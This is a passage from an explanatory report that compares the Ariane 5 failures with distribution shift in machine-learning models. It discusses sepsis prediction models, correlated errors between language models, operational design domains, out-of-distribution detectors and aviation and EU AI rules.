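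A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the flight program wanted to go due east, at 90 degrees, and assumed that the units' frame pointed to 70. It would steer 20 degrees to the right of the frame. If the frame actually pointed to 90, the rocket would head for 110. Ignoring the Earth's rotation, the tilt *i* of the resulting orbit follows from the latitude of the launch site, 5.2 degrees north, and the heading:

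cos *i* = cos 5.2° × sin 110°, which gives *i* = 20.6°.

That is very close to the orbit the satellites reached.

Arianespace (2018) said that the launcher and its flight program had worked perfectly, and that the fault was a wrong specification, which standard quality checks had missed. So, by the company's own account, standard checks had again failed to catch an error in an unusual mission. Having two units did not help, because both had the same wrong value and so agreed with each other.

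The pre-launch simulation didn't catch it either. ESA says the simulator test cannot verify a few parameters "because of their nature". It doesn't name the azimuth, but it makes the remark while describing the remedies for this failure, so the azimuth was very probably one of them. R2 had apparently become routine by then, with a gap that other checks were supposed to cover. The project had similarly relied on other checks when it left the real inertial units out of the simulations for Flight 501.

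Unlike the Flight 501 software in 1996, which could not handle the flight it was used on, the software on VA241 in 2018 worked correctly with the data it was given. R10, which asks for trajectory data in specifications, does not help when the specification contains the wrong number. The programme could handle unusual missions. It had sent Rosetta to a comet and five ATVs to the space station, on courses that plainly needed their own settings. VA241 may have been more dangerous because it looked like a normal flight, for which 90 degrees was the expected value.

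The outcome was also far milder. The satellites reached their proper orbits using their own engines, although Al Yah 3 burned so much propellant that its expected working life fell to about nine years.

The inquiry called for extra consistency checks and end-to-end verification of mission-specific values. Ariane 5 then flew 20 more times without a failure, but this is weak evidence that the new checks worked. If the old checks let through one such error in 97 flights, there was an 81 per cent chance of 20 flights without another, even with no changes.

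## Does a machine-learning model fail in the same way when its inputs change?

A machine-learning model can fail for the same underlying reason as Flight 501's inertial units: people show that it works in one set of conditions and then use it in another. But it usually fails differently. The inertial units worked until one number crossed an exact limit, and then they stopped. A model normally keeps giving answers, but more of them are wrong. Sometimes it does almost as well as before.

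The difference comes from how developers make a model. They collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. They then test the model on examples kept out of training. Because developers don't write out the rules, the finished model has no line of code like the horizontal bias (BH) conversion that a reviewer could find and check.

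### Three kinds of change

A distribution describes how often each kind of input and each right answer occurs. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the distribution in a model's training data and the one after deployment. For ordinary software, engineers would call this a change in the operational profile.

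*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of shift. The table illustrates three with an imaginary model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening, organ-damaging reaction to infection.

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer for a given input | The hospital admits older patients, but a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before |
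| Label shift | How often each answer is right | The inputs that go with each answer | Sepsis becomes rarer, but patients who have it show the same readings |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | How often each input occurs | Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, so some of the same patients now count as cases |

If *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer, covariate shift changes *p*(*x*) but not *p*(*y*|*x*), label shift changes *p*(*y*) but not *p*(*x*|*y*), and concept shift changes *p*(*y*|*x*) but not *p*(*x*). Concept shift does the most direct damage because the model learned to approximate *p*(*y*|*x*).

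Label shift can make a model much less useful. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 60 per cent of patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 60 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 40 per cent of its alarms are right. If only 20 have sepsis, it raises 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 11 per cent are right.

The Flight 501 failure most resembled covariate shift. Ariane 5 produced higher horizontal velocities than Ariane 4, but the correct way to handle a given velocity had not changed. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) distinguishes a shift from an anomaly, which is a single unusual input. The velocities on Flight 501 were a shift because the planned trajectory would have produced them on every flight.

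### How a good test score can mislead

Suppose a model looks for ships in aerial photographs. It is right on 95 per cent of daytime pictures and 60 per cent of night pictures, and night pictures make up 5 per cent of the test. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.93.

A coastguard then buys the model for searches that mostly happen after dark, so night pictures make up 60 per cent of its use:

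0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74.

The model is no worse at either kind of picture than it was in the test, but its share of wrong answers has risen from just under 7 per cent to 26 per cent because the mix of the two kinds has changed.

Separate scores for day and night would have let anyone work out the accuracy for any mix of pictures. If *r* is the share of night pictures, the accuracy is 0.95 − 0.35*r*. A larger test with the same mix would only have measured the 93 per cent more precisely, and that is the wrong number for the coastguard.

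Even then, the night score may be unreliable. A test of 1,000 pictures would include only 50 night pictures, and a score of 60 per cent on 50 pictures has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The coastguard could therefore expect an overall accuracy of between 66 and 82 per cent.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of machine learning under the car industry's safety standard, points out that a training set may contain too few safety-critical cases even when it is representative of real life, because such cases are rare.

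### How much worse can a model get?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error rate in new conditions, for models that answer yes or no. They call the old conditions the source (*s*) and the new ones the target (*t*). For any model *h* in a set of possible models *H*, the limit is

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

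Here *ε*ₛ(*h*) and *ε*ₜ(*h*) are the model's error rates in the old and new conditions.

The divergence, *d*, measures how different the old and new inputs are, counting only differences that affect how often models in *H* disagree with each other. Each pair of models has a rate of disagreement on the old inputs and another on the new ones. *d* is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2.

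The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in *H* could achieve.

If a model is wrong on 5 per cent of old inputs, *d* is 0.2 and *λ* is 3 per cent, its error rate on new inputs can't exceed 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 per cent. (The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating *d* from limited samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

People can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answers for the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. The two sets are similar if this model can't do better than guessing, and the divergence is at its maximum if the model separates them perfectly.

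*λ* is harder to measure, because it includes errors on the new inputs, which nobody can count without the right answers. Concept shift can raise *λ* without changing the divergence. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every right answer flips between yes and no. The divergence is zero, but any model now gets wrong what it got right before, and vice versa, so its old and new error rates add up to 100 per cent, and *λ* is 1. Ben-David and colleagues say that when *λ* is large, there is no hope of finding a good model by training on the old data alone.

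The limit can also be very loose. In the ship example, the share of night pictures rose by 55 percentage points, so ½*d* could be as high as 0.55. The formula then allows an error rate of about 62 per cent plus *λ*, when the true rate is 26 per cent. If the old and new inputs hardly overlap, ½*d* can come close to 1, and the formula rules out almost nothing, just as a rocket engineer can rule out almost nothing from a record with no flights in the right profile.

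The theorem shows that learning theory can give a statistical guarantee for inputs from outside the training distribution, but this guarantee depends on a quantity that the user usually can't measure. In practice, Dietterich (2025) is therefore close to right in writing that the theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

### Where the comparison with Flight 501 holds

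*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), a paper on when engineers may rely on a product's service record, uses Ariane as an example and concludes that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument based on Ariane 4's operational experience. The conclusion concerns conventional software. Colyer mentioned the link to machine learning in passing in a 2017 blog post on Leveson's study of spacecraft accidents, and remarked that the parallels are "not always obvious".

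Four parallels do follow from the facts of the flight.

| Parallel | Flight 501 | A machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption that was true of the old setting | BH would stay well below its limit | Patterns in the training data will hold in use |
| A good record mistaken for general proof | Successful Ariane 4 launches | A high score on test data |
| Tests drawn from the old conditions | No test of the real software on Ariane 5's trajectory | Test data from the same collection as the training data |
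| Reuse to save effort | One version of the software for two rockets | One trained model in many products |

The two kinds of failure are most alike in testing. Ben-David and colleagues note that most machine-learning research assumes that training and test data come from one fixed distribution. Holding back part of a collection for testing can show whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't reveal a change in the inputs, because the held-back part has the same mix as the rest. The Ariane engineers had a better excuse than a model's developers for their equipment tests, which followed a specification that left out the trajectory. But the programme as a whole had less excuse, because somebody on it knew the trajectory, while a model's developers may have no data at all from the place where a customer will use it.

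Reuse of trained models is common. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found that 1,209 of 2,928 systems, or 41 per cent, load pretrained models from online collections, although 80 do so only in demonstrations. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (2024) gives lower engineering costs as the motive. According to *Abstraction Engineering* (2024), developers cannot directly reuse a quality-checked AI component in a new context, because it is unclear which checks remain valid and which they must repeat. The Ariane project faced that question in 1992, when it treated the inertial units as fully qualified and left them out of the system simulations.

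People who reuse a machine-learning model often train it further on data from the new setting, whereas Ariane 5's inertial unit flew with practically the same software as Ariane 4's.

### Sepsis prediction in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used machine-learning models in medicine, and hospitals have reused it both with and without adaptation. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

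Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

The first version did badly outside the company. An external validation in 2021, as summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alarms were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

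Distribution shift was probably only part of the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons: limited ability to generalise, outcome labels that did not match a clinical definition of sepsis, and the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may only reflect that suspicion.

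In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it at four large health systems on 227,091 patient encounters recorded after it went live. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Result | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
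| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13 per cent | 26 per cent | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |

The new results are clearly better than those of the first version, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, with 7 to 14 per cent of its alarms correct. They also compare well with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

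A threshold chosen at one site can transfer poorly to another. At Michigan, the model missed 40 per cent of cases with a threshold of 14, and it would have missed more with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory's staff would have faced more false alarms if they had used Michigan's threshold, and no error message would have appeared in either case.

The study can't show how much of this variation comes from differences between patients, because each of the four sites had tuned the model separately. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30 per cent of the cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory.

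Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, come closer to isolating concept shift. They trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing doctors the scores, and graded the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The shift was almost purely conceptual because the patients and their readings stayed the same while the right answers changed.

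| Definition | Patients who met it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in training | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, used for hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients better under one of the two definitions it had not been trained on and worse under the other, so a shift does not always lower a score. AUROC, which measures this ranking, does not account for how rare the condition is. A second measure, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, was 0.24 for the training definition, 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for the Adult Sepsis Event. The last two were lower partly because those cases were rarer.

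Dutta and colleagues also provide a real counterpart to the day and night pictures. About 68 per cent of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.92 for those patients but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure of 0.89 would badly mislead a hospital that planned to use the model only on admitted patients.

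### Wrong answers instead of a shutdown

A BH value of 32,767 counts fitted, but an appreciably larger one stopped the computer. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts this sort of failure, which is common in traditional software, with the usual behaviour of a learned model. A car's perception system, for example, may classify a truck as sky and keep running without a crash or an error message.

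A model's confidence is an imperfect warning. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook on machine learning, says that models are generally more confident about data like their training data, but that they can also be wrong with high confidence.

Stopping with an error was no advantage on Flight 501, because the flight did not need the horizontal bias value (BH). People normally want to use a machine-learning model's output, so a wrong output matters.

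Flight 501 also had a silent failure. After the active unit stopped, the on-board computer interpreted the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and used them to steer. This failure resembles a typical model failure more closely than the overflow does, because a wrong value arrived in an acceptable form and no check rejected it.

The other big difference is that a model's limits are much harder to locate than BH's. Engineers could have written BH's limit down in one line of code, as Jézéquel and Meyer did. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The numbers in a photograph taken at night fall within the same range, so a range check of the kind that BH lacked would accept every one of them. But together they form a different pattern, and nobody knows exactly which patterns the model can handle.

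*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes an experiment in which a neural network steered a simulated aircraft along a runway using camera images. The researchers moved the simulated time of day from 5 pm towards 10 pm, and the steering failed at 6.20 pm. Nobody could have found that time by reading the network's code, whereas an engineer could have found the limit of 32,767 in the inertial unit's code. This single simulated case shows that a change in inputs can make a network fail, but not how often such failures happen.

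### Models that keep working

A signed 16-bit integer can never hold 40,000, but a machine-learning model is trained to generalise from examples and may well give the right answer for an input unlike any in its training data.

Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will get worse, has held up well on average, but its performance has varied widely between studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies covering 542,983 encounters and found an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in the company's own tests. It estimated that chance could not explain 97 per cent of the variation between studies, so a hospital could not assume that it would get the average result.

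*Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* also reports a fall from 0.82 in training to 0.79 in validation across many models. This is weaker evidence about new settings because some validations used data from the same source as the training data.

At Mass General Brigham, researchers found no decline in the model's performance from the passage of time alone. Its training data ended in May 2023, and the evaluation ran for five and a half months from March 2024.

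Training on broader data has not removed the problem, although it might be expected to reduce it because fewer inputs would be new. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* cites recent benchmarks in which even foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) that specialise in one field perform better under some kinds of shift than others.

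A change of conditions is a reason to test a model again, and the model may pass or fail. For the horizontal bias variable, BH, one multiplication would have shown whether the value would overflow.

### Would a different model make a good backup?

Flight 501's standby unit was useless because it was identical to the active one. A company that relies on a language model can easily add a second one from another supplier, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

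Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
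|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |

This matters for a backup because comparing two answers can't reveal a mistake when both answers are wrong in the same way. Suppose two models are both wrong on 40 questions out of 1,000. The comparison misses about 13 errors if their wrong answers match a third of the time, and 24 if they match 60 per cent of the time.

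Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22 per cent of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A buyer who chose them as independent checks on each other would have had little more protection than Ariane 5 had from its two identical units.

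Choosing a model from a different supplier helped only slightly. On Helm, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company matched 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. The researchers estimated that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, matched 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A concurrent study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

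Several limitations weaken these figures a little. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would tend to pick the same ones. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be counted as sharing an error, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026, and it did not measure whether models agree more or less on inputs unlike their training data, which is the case most like Flight 501.

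Still, the same pattern appeared when the researchers used 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task with no answer key. They then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that agreement is presumably correct, since a few applicants may suit no employer, but the models' rankings are far from independent.

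Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The partners who approved leaving BH unprotected had a similar weakness as reviewers because they all accepted the same reasoning.

A second model can still be worth having, just as majority voting still helped in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents.

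## Can a machine-learning model be given a stated operating limit?

A machine-learning model can be given a stated operating limit, but the limit is less informative than the one engineers could have set for Flight 501's inertial units. They could have stated a maximum horizontal velocity during alignment, compared the planned flight with it, and run one simulated flight to check. Developers of a learned model can state the conditions in which they tested it, but they usually can't say exactly where it will start to fail, and software that looks for unfamiliar inputs misses many of them. Testing the model where people will use it is therefore the most dependable of the three remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to guess which conditions matter.

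### Declaring the limits

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which developers intend an automated or learned system to work. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give daytime operation from 10 am to 2 pm as an example of a constraint in aviation. They also suggest constraints on altitude, lighting, weather and location.

The table turns this into an invented ODD for a camera system that finds the runway during a landing.

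| Condition | Declared limit | What can check it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 10 am to 2 pm | A clock |
| Height above the runway | 50 to 300 metres | A radio altimeter |
| Distance from the runway | 1 to 6 kilometres | Satellite navigation |
| Visibility | At least 5 kilometres, no rain, snow or fog | The airport's weather report |
| Place | Three named airports | Satellite navigation |

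Ordinary instruments can check every line without using the model. When the simulated aircraft's steering failed at 6.20 pm, it would already have been outside this time limit for more than four hours.

Separate limits can still allow combinations that don't occur in normal operation. An aircraft on a normal three-degree approach is about 260 metres up when it is 5 kilometres from the runway, and about 50 metres up at 1 kilometre. A height of 260 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre satisfies both lines of the table, but the camera's view would be quite unlike that on a normal approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in the March 2024 issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which allows the range for one condition to depend on the value of another.

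### Why a range for each input is not enough

Input ranges work well as operating limits for some models. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) applies its method to a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The original system looks up its advice in a table too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers, so engineers use neural networks to compress it. The inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and the table already contains the right answers. Compressing the table with a network alone introduces errors, but a hybrid design called Safety Net can guarantee that the compressed data are correct.

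Ranges don't work for photographs. A range check on pixel values would accept night pictures, and would usually accept even a runway picture with its pixels shuffled into noise.

Text has the same problem. A language model receives text as code numbers for words or pieces of words, and every number in its vocabulary is valid. "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" contain the same words, so a limit on individual words cannot distinguish them.

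EASA therefore says that some conditions need a "semantic" definition, especially in computer vision. Developers describe the scene, for example by its weather or time of year, instead of the pixels, and experts review the description. However, the description covers only the conditions somebody thought of. If nobody considered low sun on a wet runway, the ODD will have no entry for it, much as nobody on Ariane 5 connected the new trajectory with horizontal bias (BH).

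An ODD also gives a weaker guarantee than BH's limit did. Any value below 32,767 counts was certain to fit, but a model shown a picture from within its ODD, such as one taken at noon in clear weather, is only likely to answer correctly, at roughly the rate measured in tests.

### What current rules require

EASA's Concept Paper asks developers to define the operational design domain (ODD) and to build in monitoring of the model's inputs, outputs and confidence. The input check covers distribution as well as range, so it should detect a shift to mostly dusk pictures even if each picture is acceptable on its own.

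The paper also covers reuse. If a developer wants a function approved at one airport to be approved at another, EASA expects the developer to re-examine the boundaries of the ODD, gather new data for whatever differs, and repeat much of the model's verification, even if the model has not changed. Developers have less to redo under the civil aircraft standard DO-178C when they move conventional software to another aircraft at the same level of criticality.

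Aviation standards grade the development of critical items from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. EASA will initially limit models trained on labelled examples to level C and below. An airliner's equivalent of Ariane's inertial unit would normally be too critical to use such a model.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are drafting a joint aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and "frozen", meaning they stop learning before approval. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists publication for the end of December, with supporting guidance to follow in mid-2027.

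The EU's AI Act, which applies far beyond aviation, requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to state an intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Their data must suit the setting in which the system will operate, and the system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The Act sets no figure for that level and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones these duties and gives the lateness of the standards as one reason.

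The same law mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Under this exemption, the duties might not apply to an old model used unchanged in new conditions, although using unchanged equipment in new conditions was the danger on Flight 501. The Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring new aviation rules to take its requirements "into account".

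EASA has begun to write such rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a general proposal would come first, and a second in 2026 would apply it to each area of aviation. A status paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a regulators' conference in September lists only the general proposal. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a new issue of the Concept Paper that adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems.

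| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published for consultation on 10 November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
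| AI Act, high-risk AI in products under EU product-safety law | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |

### An out-of-distribution detector, step by step

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. One of the simplest detectors relies on the model's own confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) say in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is still competitive with the best.

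Suppose a model labels pictures as runway, taxiway or road. For each picture it produces three raw numbers, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and turns them into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

The detector's score is the largest of the three probabilities. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding, so the score is 0.94. Raw numbers of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the score is 0.40.

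The developer then needs a threshold. A common method is to run the model on familiar pictures that it did not train on, and choose the score that 95 per cent of them exceed. If that score is 0.62, the detector raises an alarm for any picture that scores lower. About 5 per cent of familiar pictures will therefore cause false alarms.

The threshold doesn't determine how many unfamiliar pictures the detector will miss. A canal at dusk is long, straight and pale, so the model might classify it as a road with a probability of 0.97, and the detector would raise no alarm. Li and colleagues measured the miss rate for 14 image models and several confidence-based scores. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, the detectors missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

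The table applies those rates to 10,000 pictures, taking the share missed as exactly 60 per cent.

| Unfamiliar pictures among 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7 per cent |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 89 per cent |

Such a detector is unreliable on a single picture, but it could still reveal a lasting change. Familiar pictures set off alarms 5 per cent of the time, while the rate in the bottom row is 22.5 per cent. Over 100 pictures, that means about 5 alarms compared with about 22, a difference unlikely to be due to chance if the pictures were independent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* says that detectors need to find both single unfamiliar inputs and shifts in the data as a whole.

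Counting alarms doesn't always work either. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither. It was right on 96 per cent of familiar examples. The detectors missed more than 95 per cent of the examples in one unfamiliar collection of text and more than 92 per cent in another. A detector that misses 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs raises alarms on the other 5 per cent, the same rate as for familiar ones, so the number of alarms would not change.

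### Does the score measure the right thing?

A common objection to these detectors is that a model may still classify an unfamiliar input correctly. Li and colleagues also argue that most detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. A confidence score measures how strongly the model favours one label over the others. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may give an aeroplane a high score if the aeroplane shares whatever feature the model uses to separate them. A familiar photograph containing two objects may get a low score because two labels fit.

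Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, instead of using the model's confidence. They depend on the model having learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The model had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, and the detector separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

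Adding a category for "anything else" helps only if the developer can collect the right examples of it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The model correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Larger models made fewer errors but still made some.

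Li and colleagues call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong for a detector that only has to pick up a large, lasting change. Their evidence is a much stronger argument against relying on a detector to reject each bad input. It doesn't apply to the checks in the runway table, because a clock or an altimeter doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

Training a model to flag unfamiliar inputs can also make it less useful. One popular method trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues found that this method reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on pictures that had changed in appearance but still belonged to the familiar categories. If a hospital's new scanner produces slightly different images, a model that still classifies them correctly is more useful than one that keeps flagging them.

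### What should happen after an alarm?

A sepsis model can withhold its score and alert the ward when it is given data from an unfamiliar kind of patient, because doctors can assess the patient without it. A model landing an aircraft cannot safely shut down 100 metres above the runway unless something else can take over the steering. On Flight 501, the inertial units' only planned response to the error was to shut down, and with no working backup the rocket lost its guidance.

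*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of risks and defences, describes two alternatives. Black-Box Simplex switches to a backup controller when a safety condition requires it, and FORTRESS links the detection of unfamiliar conditions to fallback planning. Both need a backup that works in the conditions that triggered it. In fog, for example, a radio landing aid may still work when a second camera would be little help.

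An alarm must also come early enough for the pilot to act on it. If the runway camera takes ten pictures a second, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. No crew would tolerate that, so the designer might make the detector wait for a pattern over 100 pictures. That takes ten seconds, during which an airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers 700 metres. The pilot then needs a few more seconds to understand the alarm and take over. EASA warns in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

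*Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing the whole chain with the alert delayed, the monitor disabled or the backup controller unavailable. On Ariane 5, a test with both inertial units stopped would have shown engineers that the on-board computer would use diagnostic data to steer the rocket.

### Testing where people will use the model

A silent trial is the closest equivalent to running the inertial unit's real software on Ariane 5's trajectory. The model processes live inputs at the new site, but nobody acts on its outputs until the developer or customer has compared them with what happened. Mass General Brigham evaluated its sepsis model this way.

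Such tests do catch failures. It took a study of a hospital's own patients to reveal how many cases Epic's first sepsis model missed.

Finding a failure that large doesn't take much data. Suppose a supplier says its model catches 60 per cent of cases, but at a new hospital it catches 33 per cent, as Epic's did. Among 30 cases, the hospital would expect 18 catches and see about 10. If the supplier's figure were right, a result that low would have well under a 1 per cent chance. At Mass General Brigham's rate of about 3 cases per 100 patients, a hospital would need roughly 1,000 patients to see 30 cases. A drop from 60 to 55 per cent is much harder to detect, and showing it as clearly would take around 860 cases, or 29,000 patients.

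A trial covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. A summer trial won't show how the model handles winter influenza, so somebody has to keep monitoring the model after release. This is difficult because the right answers may arrive late or never. The model's alarms can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If doctors respond to an alarm by treating a patient early and sepsis never develops, a useful warning may be recorded as a false alarm.

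EASA wants systems to record enough data for developers to look for drift, a gradual change in inputs compared with the original operational design domain (ODD). Developers can use drift to decide when a new test is due, but not to determine whether the system's answers have become worse.

There is less evidence on monitoring models through successive updates than there is for local tests. *Towards Safe World Models* found little research that evaluates systems over repeated releases, and it recommends checking whether old failures return and whether alarm thresholds still suit the new version. Results also help only if somebody acts on them, and many health care organisations kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the outside study showed its weakness.

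### Models whose makers cannot list their uses

The maker of a general-purpose language model can't list its uses the way the maker of a runway camera can list airports. Customers will ask the model to summarise contracts, write programs and answer medical questions, and some will find uses that nobody at the company imagined. The maker can forbid some uses and publish test results for others, but neither amounts to an ODD.

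Whoever builds the model into a product then has to set its limits. The AI Act similarly places the provider's duties on a company that starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. In aviation, EASA has left generative AI for later.

EASA's Concept Paper calls for developers to deactivate unused functions in ready-made models in general, which resembles the Ariane inquiry's advice to switch off alignment at lift-off. Alignment was a separate piece of code that engineers could stop. But a language model uses many of the same internal numbers to write a poem and to read a medical letter, so the developer can't simply remove its ability to write poems. The developer can instead restrict the model's inputs and outputs.

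A hospital that used a language model to sort referral letters among ten departments could accept letters only from its own clinics and reject any answer that is not one of the ten names. The second check would be as exact as a 16-bit limit, but it would not catch a letter assigned to the wrong department. To measure those errors, the hospital could run the model on 1,000 old letters whose destinations it knows and count the errors separately for each department and clinic.

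Those results apply to the version of the model that the hospital tested. If the supplier replaces the model under the same name, the hospital will have to run the test again, even if the letters and departments are unchanged.
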